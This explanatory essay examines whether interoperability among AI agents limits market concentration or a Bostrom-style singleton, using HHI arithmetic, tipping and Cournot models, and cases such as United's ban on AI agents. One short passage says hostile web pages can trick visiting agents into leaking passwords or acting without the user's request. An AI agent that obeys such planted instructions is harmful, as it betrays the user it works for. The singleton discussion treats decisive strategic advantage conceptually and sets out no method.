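# Whether interoperability among advanced AI systems affects market concentration and singleton outcomes

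## What interoperability, market concentration and a singleton are

Interoperability among AI systems is the ability of separately made systems to exchange messages, tasks, data or learned content and to use what they receive. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether advanced systems will need it, and about what would follow if they did. If systems from many makers have to work together, that might prevent any single company from taking the whole market, and any single agency from controlling the world. These outcomes are very different, so an argument against one may not apply to the other.

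### Four kinds of interoperability

Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book a flight from Chicago to Lisbon. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and other services. She rents hers from one company, and the airline sells seats through an agent built by a different company. Her agent sends the dates and a price limit, and the airline's agent returns an offer. After she approves it, her agent pays and the airline's agent issues the ticket.

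AI agents from two different companies usually interoperate through a protocol, a published set of rules for connecting and exchanging requests and results. Neither company has to know how the other's agent works inside, as long as both follow the rules.

A real booking has come fairly close to this. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes how an agent from the company Booked AI found, paid for and ticketed a seat on a major international airline. The agent fetched the airline's offer through Travelport, a travel distribution firm, using an existing industry standard for airline offers. After the customer confirmed the flight and fare, Mastercard's system let the agent pay with a token in place of the card number. The system also checked the payment against what the customer had approved, and would have stopped it if the two didn't match. However,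 the airline used an ordinary booking system rather than an agent.

An agent without a protocol can sometimes fall back on web pages designed for people, though this can be slow. For Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, a reporter asked Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight from Washington to Cancún. The agent clicked through dozens of Google Flights screens and took 21 minutes to find a $767 fare. Google's conversational search found one $138 cheaper in under ten seconds. This was a single trial, and the agent was working on its own maker's site.

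If the traveller wants to switch to another company's agent, she needs portability, the ability to move a customer's data and software from one provider to another. John Thornhill, in *AI travel agents?*, a commentary for the Financial Times, points out that an effective travel agent would need access to information such as her location, bank account, passwords and email, and that Google could, with her permission, pull in data from its other services. After a year the agent would also hold her record of past trips and any routines she had set up on it. If she can't take these with her, she may stay with a provider she would otherwise leave, which economists call lock-in. A perfect protocol between agents wouldn't solve this, because her agent could deal with every airline and still be very hard to give up. She could use several competing providers at once (multi-homing), but she would have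 to set each one up separately.

Platform access is permission for an AI provider to reach users through another firm's app, operating system or service. On 11 November 2026 United Airlines denied it to outside AI agents that lack its prior written permission. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that the ban applies even when a traveller has willingly shared their login. It also covers travel agencies and booking aggregators, and United says it will cancel reservations that break the rule without notice. The airline cited security and compliance, because an agent might buy something by mistake and a human passenger has to acknowledge at check-in that the bags contain no explosives. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, also gave a commercial reason, saying at an event that week, "I don't want to create another middleman."

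Other firms have chosen differently. Southwest launched a ChatGPT plugin that lets customers search and compare flights, then finish the purchase on Southwest's own website. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent that can use other apps and make payments. The Paypers' *United Airlines restricts AI agents over security risks* notes that Amazon blocked Muse, while Walmart partnered with Meta. That two big retailers made opposite decisions about the same agent suggests that access depends at least partly on business strategy, so a provider can't rely on good engineering alone to get it.

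Sharing learned content would go much further than any of this. Learned content is what a system has acquired through training or experience, as distinct from its basic design. (The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have argued over how much of it AI systems could share, call it "cognitive content".) For example, the airline's agent might have handled millions of disrupted journeys and become very good at judging which connections will fail. It could send the traveller's agent a message warning that fifty minutes in Frankfurt is too tight. Sharing the learned content would mean handing over the skill itself, so that the traveller's agent could judge connections at any airport on its own. The two systems may differ so much inside that there is no obvious way to transfer the skill, and the airline may not want to give away something it paid to develop.

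A reader therefore learns little from the statement that AI systems "interoperate". United's ban shut the agents out even though every protocol still worked. Two companies could let their agents exchange messages while making it difficult for customers to switch between them, and without sharing anything their systems had learned.

### Market concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI. To compute it, take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

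HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares. Four firms with 25 per cent each give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and one firm with the whole market gives the maximum, 100² = 10,000. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) uses the example of a market with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, which gives 2,600. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises quickly as one firm's lead grows. A four-firm market in which the leader has 70 per cent and the others have 10 per cent each gives 5,200.

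When all firms are the same size, the HHI is 10,000 divided by the number of firms. US competition agencies generally treat a market with an HHI between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A market with five AI companies of equal size would therefore count as highly concentrated, with an HHI of 2,000, while one with six would count as moderately concentrated, at about 1,667.

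The agencies also use the index to judge mergers. If firms with shares a and b combine, the HHI rises by (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab. A merger of two of the four equal firms adds 2 × 25 × 25 = 1,250 points, which brings the HHI to 3,750. Under *Guideline 1* of the Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger would substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market.

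The HHI depends heavily on how one defines the market. Suppose ten companies sell AI travel agents in equal shares, and all ten rent the underlying model from the same supplier. The HHI is 1,000 for the travel agents and 10,000 for the models they run on. Both figures are correct, but quoting only the lower one leaves out the supplier, which probably holds the power.

The index also doesn't measure how easily customers can leave. A company with 70 per cent of a market has to be more careful about its prices if users can move their data elsewhere in an afternoon than if they are locked in. Better portability could therefore weaken a leader considerably before the HHI moved, so an unchanged HHI is poor evidence that interoperability has had no effect. Multi-homing also makes market shares depend more on whether they are measured by users or revenue, since a customer who uses three providers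 may count as a user of each but spend almost all their money with one.

### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

The word "singleton" comes from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency's powers would include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

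A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a tyranny or a superintelligent machine so powerful that nothing else could thwart its plans. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no leader. For example, a moral code might tell its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents accept the code and can monitor and enforce compliance, the others have a selfish reason to join. Bostrom counts the code as a singleton if it is prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across the world. He says the same of a world in which all sufficiently advanced cultures happen to converge on the same basic values.

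Bostrom's sense of "agency" is very broad, and it is reasonable to question whether it should cover both a shared code and a dictator. He groups them because each can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race that no participant can safely leave on its own. A singleton need not interfere much with daily life. It might contain a huge variety of independent agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does, and only enforce a few background rules.

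Bostrom holds that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. His main worry is that a bad singleton would leave no other states to limit the harm. When one state among many goes wrong, others can overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or serve as a better example.

An agent could establish a singleton by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, another of Bostrom's terms. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, defines it as a position of superiority sufficient for an agent to achieve complete world domination. Whether an agent has this advantage depends on its opposition, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve nothing today. An agent that has the advantage may also choose not to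 use it. The United States alone had nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, but it did not set up a world government, however large that advantage was. States or AI systems could also form a singleton by agreement, without any of them ever having been far ahead.

### Why a monopoly is not a singleton

If one company sold every AI service on Earth, the market's HHI would be 10,000, and the company could probably charge what it liked until somebody stopped it. But governments could still tax it, a legislature could cap its prices, a court could order its break-up, and the police could arrest its directors. The company would have neither of the powers on Bostrom's list, because it would be subject to authorities it did not control.

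This assumes a functioning state, in which judges can enforce their orders and tax collectors and soldiers answer to the government. That assumption might not hold if a monopolist's systems ran the tax office and the army and the monopolist could switch them off. The danger would then come from that control rather than from market share, so a company with 40 per cent of the market and the same control over the army would be just as dangerous.

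A singleton can also exist without a monopoly. If a world republic had a thousand AI companies of equal size, the HHI would be 10, which indicates a highly competitive market, but there would still be a single agency at the top. That agency might even maintain the competition by enforcing competition law. A secret military project that sells nothing could create a singleton if it gained a decisive strategic advantage and used it. The project would have no market share, so neither the HHI nor data on AI sales would give any warning.

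### Three claims that are easy to run together

The hope that interoperability will protect the world from a single ruler rests on a chain of three claims:

1. Advanced AI systems will need to interoperate with systems from other makers.
2. Interoperability limits market concentration.
3. Limited concentration prevents a singleton.

Each of them can fail while the other two hold. An agent that can use any web page as a person does has less need of an agreed interface, though the page's owner must still tolerate it. A provider that supplied both the traveller's agent and the airline's would not need outsiders for that booking. Firms that shut agents out may also lose very little, at least for now. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that, according to Uber, AI agents accounted for 500 food orders and four rides out of 320 million trips and deliveries in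 the week of Halloween. Those numbers could be out of date in a year or two, so they are weak evidence about advanced systems, but they do explain why an airline can refuse agents today.

Interoperability might also become universal and leave the market just as concentrated. If every agent can book with every airline, travellers can pick the best agent, and they may all pick the same one. If one company has 80 per cent of the market, the HHI is at least 6,400, however open the protocols are. Concentration could also move to the firms that run the connections. Booked AI's purchase passed through Travelport and Mastercard, and many small competing agents could still depend on a few such firms.

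Limited market concentration does not rule out a singleton, as the examples of the world republic and the secret project show. A third example would be four AI companies that each kept a quarter of the market while their systems agreed to act as one.

If one of the claims fails, the opposite conclusion doesn't follow. Even if advanced systems didn't need each other, the market might stay divided because regulators intervened or customers liked variety. The kind of interoperability also matters. Portability and platform access most directly affect whether customers can leave a leading company and whether its rivals can reach them. Sharing learned content affects whether one AI project could become so much more capable than the others that nobody could resist it, much more than portability or platform access does.

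## The view that compatible systems prevent a single winner

The claim that interoperability limits market concentration comes mostly from the economics of network effects, and the single winner it concerns is a monopolist rather than a singleton. A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or compatible products. When the effect is strong, a small lead can grow until one product takes nearly the whole market, which economists call tipping. But if customers of any provider can reach the customers of every other, the biggest provider's size gives its customers no extra benefit.

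### How compatibility removes the advantage of size

The standard account is Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). A telephone is more useful when more people have one. The effect is less direct for a personal computer, which becomes more useful as it grows popular because more software is written for it. AI agents could have both kinds of network effect, since an agent is more useful if it can deal with many other agents and if developers write many tools for it. In each case, a product's network includes the users of every product that works with it. Two incompatible telephone companies have separate networks, and connecting them gives every customer access to one larger network.

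Suppose two AI providers have 70 million and 30 million users, and each user gets $0.10 of value a month for every million people they can reach. Without compatibility, the larger provider's users get $7 a month from the network and the smaller provider's users get $3. With full compatibility, everyone can reach all 100 million people, so both groups get $10. The larger provider still has 70 million users, but its $4 advantage is gone, so its size gives new customers no reason to prefer it.

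In Katz and Shapiro's model, customers choose a product before they know how many others will choose it, and each will pay a basic amount plus an amount that grows with the size of the network she expects. An outcome is an equilibrium only if these expectations turn out to be correct. When all the products are compatible, there is exactly one equilibrium, in which every firm has the same share. When they are incompatible, an equal split is still possible, but the same costs and tastes may also allow a lopsided split or a monopoly, which can arise just because everybody expects it.

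Let A be the most that anyone would pay for a product with no other users, and let v(A) be the extra value of belonging to a network of A users. The model uses units that make customers and money comparable. A monopoly equilibrium exists if v(A) ≥ A. An entrant that nobody expects to succeed can offer only the basic product, and under this condition the monopolist's network is valuable enough for its price that no customer would pay the entrant anything.

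In Katz and Shapiro's model, firms have equal shares under compatibility partly because the model assumes they have the same costs and equally good products. The result supports the claim that compatibility removes one reason for firms to become unequal, not that it makes them equal.

### When a market tips

A simpler model shows how much compatibility it takes to prevent tipping. Two equally good providers, A and B, charge the same price, and every customer uses one of them. Customers are spread evenly by taste along a line from 0 to 1, with A's keenest fans at 0 and B's at 1. A customer at x loses tx by using A and t(1 − x) by using B, so t is what the keenest fan of one provider loses by using the other. The strength of the network effect, b, is the value of reaching everyone. The degree of compatibility, θ, runs from 0, where the rival's users are out of reach, to 1, where they are as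 easy to reach as the provider's own.

If A has a share s of the market, the customer at x gets:

from A: b[s + θ(1 − s)] − tx

from B: b[(1 − s) + θs] − t(1 − x)

Subtracting the second line from the first, A is better for her by b(1 − θ)(2s − 1) + t(1 − 2x). Some customer is exactly indifferent, and everyone to her left chooses A, so her position on the line is A's new share:

new share = ½ + [b(1 − θ)/t] × (s − ½)

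Each time customers reconsider, A's lead over an even split changes by the factor b(1 − θ)/t. If b(1 − θ) is greater than t, the lead grows until A has the whole market. If it is smaller, the lead shrinks away. With b = 1.5 and t = 1, the factor is 1.5 when θ = 0 and 0.75 when θ = 0.5. Starting from a share of 52 per cent, A's position develops like this:

| Times customers have reconsidered | A's share at θ = 0 | A's share at θ = 0.5 |
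|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 54.5% | 51.1% |
| 4 | 60.1% | 50.6% |
| 6 | 72.8% | 50.4% |
| 8 | 100% | 50.2% |

Compatibility doesn't have to be perfect to prevent tipping. In this example, any θ above 1/3 is enough, because the threshold is 1 − t/b. A stronger network effect raises the threshold, to 2/3 if b = 3. In the case with 70 million and 30 million users, b is $10 a month. Without compatibility, that market tips unless the keenest fans of the smaller provider would pay at least $10 a month to avoid the larger one. At θ = 0.5, they would only need to be willing to pay $5 a month.

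The model has no room for price cuts, which a struggling provider would surely try (and a rich leader could match). It also assumes equal quality, and this matters more for AI. If every customer thinks A is better by an amount q, and the market doesn't tip, A's share settles at:

½ + q / (2[t − b(1 − θ)])

With b = 1.5, t = 1 and a modest quality advantage of q = 0.1, A gets 70 per cent of the market at θ = 0.5 and 55 per cent at full compatibility (θ = 1), so the HHI falls from 5,800 to 5,050. But if q is greater than t, everybody chooses A even at θ = 1, so compatibility alone can't stop a far more capable AI from taking the whole market.

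### Why the leader often prefers incompatibility

In the dollar example, the leader has reason to resist compatibility even though it would make the leader's own users $3 a month better off. Without compatibility, the leader can charge $4 more than its rival and still offer a customer with no strong tastes an equally good deal. Compatibility removes that premium, and the leader can't easily charge for the extra $3 of value because the rival now offers the same network.

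In *Connectivity in the Commercial Internet* (1999), Crémer, Rey and Tirole modeled this trade-off for internet backbones, the companies that carry data over long distances. They disclose that they had advised GTE, which owned a backbone, on the merger of two others, WorldCom and MCI. A link needs cooperation at both ends, so in their model the less willing firm sets the link's quality. A poor link makes both firms less attractive, which reduces the number of new customers. But it hurts the smaller firm more, because its customers depend more on reaching people outside their own network. The larger firm therefore loses some business because fewer new customers join, but gains some because of its advantage over the smaller firm.

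A numerical example based on their formulas shows when the larger firm profits from cutting the link. Suppose the two firms have 100 million existing customers who can't leave, and compete for up to 100 million new ones. The network effect is half as strong as the level at which the market in their model would tip to one firm, and serving each new customer costs half the most that anyone would pay for the basic service. With a perfect link, each firm signs up about 33 million people. If the existing customers are split 70 to 30 and the leader cuts the link, it signs up 35 million and the follower 15 million. The leader's profit from new customers rises by about 10 per cent, even though 17 million fewer people sign up in total. With a 60 to 40 split, the leader would sign up only 30 million if it cut the link, so it stays connected. For these values, cutting the link is profitable only if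 the leader has more than two-thirds of the existing customers.

A market leader's attitude to open standards may therefore be a poor guide to its future behaviour. An AI company with 40 per cent of a market could support them sincerely and profitably, then no longer want to once it had 70 per cent.

Crémer and colleagues find that when four firms are the same size, none wants to weaken its links to the others. A firm that cut off one rival would gain no advantage over that rival and would fall behind the other two. If two of the four merge, the new firm still wouldn't cut off both remaining rivals, but it may profit from cutting off just one. The merged firm can then reach three-quarters of existing customers, while the rival it cut off can reach only half. With a strong enough network effect, that rival can end up with no new customers. So counting a leading AI company's connections might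 give false reassurance if its connection to the one rival it feared was poor.

The leader's reluctance matters mainly if it has a veto. Katz and Shapiro distinguish a joint standard, which every participating firm has to accept, from an adapter, which one firm can build alone. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframes run software written for IBM's. Unless the firms can compensate each other, a standard fails if it would hurt any of them, and the largest firm is the most likely to object. A firm will build an adapter if it benefits from doing so, and the leader can only try to obstruct it, perhaps in court. Katz and Shapiro conclude that if adapting costs almost nothing and there are no other barriers to entry, the market will be perfectly competitive. They add in a footnote that this may not be the best outcome for society, because a firm that can't profit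 from a large network has less reason to invest in building one.

A cheap adapter can also do harm if it works badly. Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, found that although markets without converters are often inefficient, having converters available can make matters worse. This could happen with the two AI providers if each of the smaller one's 30 million users preferred it by $3 a month. Without a converter, a user who moved to the leader would gain $4 of network value, so they would all move. Everyone would then get $10 of network value, less $3 for each user who moved, for a total of $910 million a month. A converter that worked half as well as full compatibility would narrow the gap in network value to $2, so nobody would move. The leader's users would get $8.50 each and the others $6.50, for a total of only $790 million.

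That comparison leaves out prices. The $120 million difference is $1.20 per user, so if the monopolist in the first case would charge more than $1.20 a month extra, customers are better off with two providers and a mediocre converter. Farrell and Saloner also found that the sole supplier of one of the technologies may have an incentive to make conversion costly.

### Agents as adapters

*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that agents built on large language models let anyone connect services that use different data formats. An agent can read the specifications of two services, match their data, and write the code to convert one format into the other. Work that took engineers weeks now takes a few prompts. If a service has no interface for software, or keeps it closed, the agent can use the website as a person would. A company can hardly block this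 without also blocking its human customers. Marro and Torr conclude that interoperability becomes very cheap and "effectively unavoidable". In the tipping model, this means θ rises whether or not the leader agrees.

Their main evidence that agents can do this is WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. The best score by an agent rose from 8.87 per cent in March 2023 to 71.6 per cent in January 2026, against 78.24 per cent for humans. That gap is less than seven percentage points, so lack of skill is unlikely to hold agents back for long. However, WebArena's sites are copies that researchers run for testing, and nobody is trying to keep agents out of them, which weakens this evidence.

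Farrell and Simcoe (2011) list four paths to compatibility: uncoordinated adoption, negotiation in a standards body, following a leader, and converters together with multi-homing. An agent makes the converter path much cheaper, but it doesn't give the two sides the shared definitions that a negotiated standard would. If two companies agree on a date format, both know that 03/04 means 3 April. An agent that guesses may read a traveller's passport expiry date as 4 March, and she might not find out until she gets to the airport. Marro and Torr acknowledge the danger of such silent errors, and warn that a small change to a website can break a connection in ways that are hard to trace.

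Security faults may be worse. An attacker can write a web page that tricks a visiting agent into revealing passwords or taking actions its user never asked for. Such an attack can do more damage when the agent connects more services, so a very good adapter is also an attractive target. A cautious customer might reasonably give her agent access to only two or three accounts, which would reduce the compatibility she gets in practice.

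Marro and Torr regard these as engineering and governance problems that researchers can solve. This is plausible for silent errors and security faults, though nobody knows how long it will take. Refusal of access is harder to solve because the companies blocking agents will adapt. Many websites' terms of service prohibit automated use, and the internet company Cloudflare offers a tool that leads suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages full of nonsense. United and Amazon have already turned agents away. If Crémer and colleagues are right about incentives, the firms with the largest networks will try hardest to keep agents out.

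Marro and Torr's remedy also partly undermines their claim that interoperability is unavoidable. They want agents to carry signed permission documents specifying which services they may use, how often, and what they may do with the data. They also want agents to respect the same billing, rate limits and contracts as human developers. These rules are sensible, but a platform that sets the limits and prices can use them to keep out a rival's agents. An agent that obeys the rules leaves the platform much of its power to block access, while one that ignores them risks lawsuits and countermeasures. Katz and Shapiro made a similar point in 1985, writing that patent and copyright law largely determines whether compatibility works like a joint standard or like an adapter. For agents, the corresponding question is whether an agent using its user's login legally counts as the user.

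### Agents and the cost of switching

Even if agents couldn't connect rival networks, they might make it easier to leave one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that much of what keeps customers with a bank, a payroll provider or a business database is the hassle of moving. Someone has to transfer records, update recurring payments, change settings and tell everyone concerned. These tasks suit agents because they have clear tests of success, such as whether a payment went through. An agent could convert the data, test the new system, and run it alongside the old one until their results matched.

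The saving could lead many more customers to switch. Suppose a better provider is worth $2 more a month to a customer, and switching takes ten hours that she values at $20 each. The move would take 100 months to pay off the $200 of her time, so she stays with her current provider. If an agent does the work and she spends half an hour checking it, the cost falls to $10 and the move pays off in five months. A leader that relied on its customers' inertia would have to lower its prices or improve its product.

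Agents also make it easier to use several networks at once, which is called multi-homing. People often stay on a network because their friends or customers are there, and they would lose touch if they moved alone. Catalini and colleagues point out that an agent can post to several networks and gather the replies in one place. The user can then join a new network without leaving the old one, so people don't have to coordinate a move.

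This saves labour, but a second subscription still costs money. When Crémer and colleagues allowed customers to connect to several backbones, their main results still held, because each firm's price reflected the customers that only it could reach. In the example of the two AI providers, a user of the smaller one gains $7 of network value by adding the leader, while a user of the leader gains only $3 by adding the smaller one, so the leader can charge more. If people do take second subscriptions, the smaller firm's customers are more likely to do so, and the leader becomes a service that everybody has to buy. Agents should make much more difference where the second service is free.

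Catalini and colleagues name two kinds of lock-in that remain when the labour disappears. One is context that a customer can't export, such as a history of interactions that a provider has used to train a better model. The traveller's agent could hand over a list of her past trips, but not what its maker had learned from millions of such trips. This weakens the case for compatibility among AI providers in particular. If a large user base makes the AI itself better, the leader's size gives it a quality advantage, the q of the tipping model, and letting customers of different providers exchange messages doesn't reduce that advantage.

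Switching systems also requires coordination, and counterparties may refuse to move. An agent can copy a company's entire record of its suppliers to a new trading system, but it can't make the suppliers join. Running both systems helps only if the suppliers are willing to use one of them to deal with the company. The problem is milder in payroll, where records become easier to move but the old provider still has the history of tax filings and controls, and is still responsible for correcting mistakes in them.

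They also rank network effects by how well they should withstand agents. The weakest depend on volume, such as a marketplace's number of listings, because agents can copy genuine listings to a competitor or generate fake activity. A marketplace's record of fraud and past disputes should last longer, since it makes each new transaction easier to check and a newcomer can't generate a genuine one. Shared norms and legitimacy should last longest. For example, anyone can copy Bitcoin's code, but not its users' agreement that this ledger is the one that counts. The ranking is a prediction from their theory, not a measurement. If it is right, agents will erode the network effects that are easiest to count, and a leader's remaining advantages will be hard for outsiders to see.

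Catalini and colleagues also expect platforms to respond with identity gates, which check that a human is present before allowing access. An agent can imitate scrolling and clicking, so behaviour alone won't reveal it, but it may not be able to prove that it is a person. Such a gate could be as effective as a closed interface at stopping an agent from moving its user's data.

### Lock-in to the agent

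If AI agents become the standard way to connect otherwise incompatible services, customers may find it easy to change airlines, shops and banks but hard to change agents. Marro and Torr warn that lock-in may move from the services to the models and software frameworks that agents run on. An agent provider with enough users gains bargaining power over the services it connects, and it may steer customers towards those that pay it.

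This could create a network effect among agents even if none existed before. A retailer that admits only a few outside agents will probably choose ones with many users. That access attracts more users to those agents, which makes other retailers more likely to admit them. Marro and Torr recommend open-source agents and models as the best defence, along with adapters between competing protocols, so that a customer could switch agents as easily as her agent lets her switch between other services.

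The number of companies that can afford to offer such an agent is a separate question. Katz and Shapiro predicted perfect competition under cheap adapters, but they assumed no other barriers to entry. The fixed cost of developing a leading AI model is a very large barrier.

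## The view that costs of scale concentrate the market anyway

Even if all AI products worked perfectly together, so that no provider gained from the size of its network, the market could still become a monopoly. A leading model costs a great deal to develop but very little to offer to one more customer. Suppose development costs $5 billion a year and serving each user costs $50 a year. A company with 100 million users needs $100 a year from each of them to break even. Four companies with 25 million users each need $250 per user, and together they spend $20 billion a year on development instead of $5 billion. Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can serve it more cheaply than several could. The largest firm in such a market can undercut its rivals even if its products remain fully interoperable with theirs.

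The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses this reasoning to predict that a few companies will probably dominate general-purpose AI. Whether the market supports a few companies or only one depends on how large the fixed costs are compared with what customers spend.

### What a leading model costs

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the costs of AI models into three kinds. Pre-training creates a general model and is by far the largest fixed cost. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a particular use, at a much lower fixed cost for each use. Running the model is cheap. In late 2024 OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens (fragments of words), which was probably close to its own cost. The same general model can edit text, plan holidays and check computer code, so its owner also has economies of scope, meaning that one firm can supply several services more cheaply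 than separate firms could.

The computing power for training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million, and Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that such spending had been growing about threefold a year. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives a rate of about 2.4 times a year. It also cites an April 2024 projection by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that a single training run would cost $5–10 billion by 2025–2026.

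Even a well-funded new company can't quickly buy everything it needs. One estimate in early 2024 put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at 98 per cent. Good public text is running out, and 79 per cent of US news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Developers can make up for the shortage by training on text that other models generate, but they then have to spend more on computing. Skilled researchers prefer employers that already have the chips and other skilled researchers, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move.

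*The End of the Foundation Model Era* disputes the part about data, arguing that most training text comes from public web pages that any team can process. That was a fair description of the early models, but it becomes less accurate as more sites restrict access and as companies such as Google and Meta train on material from their own platforms.

### How many firms can survive

A simple model connects these costs to the number of competitors. Customers spend a total of S a year on AI, whatever the price, and each firm has a fixed cost of F a year. The firms sell identical services, and each decides how much to supply given what the others supply, which economists call Cournot competition. If Q is the total supply, q is one firm's supply and c is the cost of supplying one more unit, the price is S/Q and a firm earns this much before fixed costs:

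(S/Q − c)q

Each firm expands until one more unit would add nothing to its profit. With n identical firms, that happens at a price of cn/(n − 1), of which a fraction 1/n is profit margin. A firm's revenue is S/n and it keeps 1/n of that, so it earns S/n² before fixed costs. Firms enter until the next one couldn't cover F:

n ≈ √(S/F), rounded down

*Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) uses the same formula. If S is $100 billion and F is $5 billion, four firms survive and each earns $6.25 billion before fixed costs. A fifth firm would reduce that to $4 billion, less than F. If F is $20 billion, only two firms survive. The HHI rises from 2,500 to 5,000, and the price rises from a third above running cost to double it. If F exceeds $25 billion, a second firm can't break even.

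Nothing in this depends on whether the products are compatible. What matters is whether customers' spending grows as fast as the cost of staying in the market. Here is what happens if spending doubles every year while the fixed cost triples:

| Year | Customers' spending | Fixed cost per firm | Surviving firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100bn | $5bn | 4 |
| 1 | $200bn | $15bn | 3 |
| 2 | $400bn | $45bn | 2 |
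| 3 | $800bn | $135bn | 2 |
| 4 | $1,600bn | $405bn | 1 |

If spending tripled as well, the market would have room for four firms throughout. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether spending or training costs will grow faster. They also note that training costs can't grow faster than the economy forever, so the last rows of the table are an illustration rather than a forecast.

In November 2024, the market looked competitive. Sixteen labs had models better than the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of everything else a year earlier. In comparisons by users, OpenAI's best model had only about a 55 per cent chance of beating Google's. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in under 20 months, and many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Entry has continued since then. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence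 markets* (2026) counts eight developers with a model that is the best available at its price, compared with two developers three years earlier.

Korinek and Vipra compare the price war to Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut each other until the price equals the running cost. At that price nobody recovers any of the fixed cost F, so if the firms expected it to last, only one of them would have a reason to be in the market. Low prices therefore show that no company has monopoly power yet, but they don't show that the market will stay competitive, because most of the competitors need something to change. In the 2000s, many digital platform markets went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before a shake-out left one or a few survivors with large profits.

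Investors can postpone a shake-out for a long time, because they would fund several entrants even if they expected only one to survive. If the winner's position will be worth $500 billion, and five companies have an equal chance of winning it, backing each one is worthwhile at any cost up to $100 billion. Elon Musk's company xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra regard this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can still enter, but such entry is also consistent with a market heading toward monopoly. Some backers have already pulled back. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with the startups Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of staying at the frontier was an important factor in these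 deals.

A better reason to expect several survivors is that customers may not see the products as identical. A law firm might pay extra for a model that makes fewer mistakes with contracts, so its supplier could keep a good profit margin during a price war over chatbots. Economies of scope limit this protection, because the owner of the best general model can adapt it to contracts for far less than it would cost to build a new model. The specialist supplier is safe only as long as its data or expertise matters more to customers than the general model's greater overall ability.

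### When firms choose how much to spend

So far F has been a cost that a firm has to pay, like the price of a factory. But AI companies decide how much to spend on the next model. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it, also give them a fair idea of what they will get for the money.

*Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton 2007, first published in 1991) explains that firms have more reason to spend on quality in a larger market, because a better product costs the same to develop whether it has a million customers or a billion. That spending is a sunk cost, which a firm can't recover by leaving the market. If customers' spending rises from $100 billion to $400 billion and the firms each respond by raising F from $5 billion to $20 billion, the market still has room for only four firms.

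Senyuta and Žigić (2012), in *Managing Spillovers*, use a version of Sutton's model in which firms first decide whether to enter, then how much to spend on quality, and then how much to sell. Customers buy whatever offers the most quality per dollar. Suppose doubling quality quadruples its cost. Each of n equal firms earns S/n² before fixed costs, as before, but competition now drives each one to spend S(n − 1)²/n³ on quality. In a $100 billion market, two firms each earn $25 billion and spend $12.5 billion. Three firms would each earn $11.1 billion and spend $14.8 billion, so one would have to leave. All of these figures grow in proportion to the market, so a third firm would lose money however large the market became.

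This is a minimum level of concentration, and a real market can be more concentrated. Sutton's evidence came from twenty food and drink markets in six countries and focused on advertising spending, so it is unclear how well the result applies to AI. OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) finds that sales are more concentrated where AI innovation is more concentrated, as Sutton's theory would predict. But this is only a correlation, and large firms may be the ones that can afford to innovate.

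Concentration of this kind isn't necessarily bad for customers. In Ford and Stern's numerical example, once the market passes a certain size, the number of firms slowly falls and prices rise, but quality improves faster than prices do, so customers keep getting more for their money. The surviving firms would worry customers less than a monopolist that had stopped investing, but this does little to address concerns about political power.

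The number of firms depends heavily on how steeply cost rises with quality. If doubling quality multiplies cost by sixteen instead of four, Senyuta and Žigić's equations allow three firms, and if it multiplies cost by about a thousand, they allow six. This gives some weight to the main claim of *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, that each extra dollar of training buys less advantage over open-source models than the last. If that is right, the leader gains little by spending more on training.

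Imitation can remove the limit on the number of firms. In Senyuta and Žigić's model, a fraction of each firm's improvements leaks to its competitors, for example when employees change jobs or a rival takes the product apart. When doubling quality costs four times as much, the market has room for four firms if a quarter of each improvement leaks. If more than half leaks, the number of firms grows without limit as the market grows. Training one model on another's outputs (distillation) is one way an AI company's improvements could leak.

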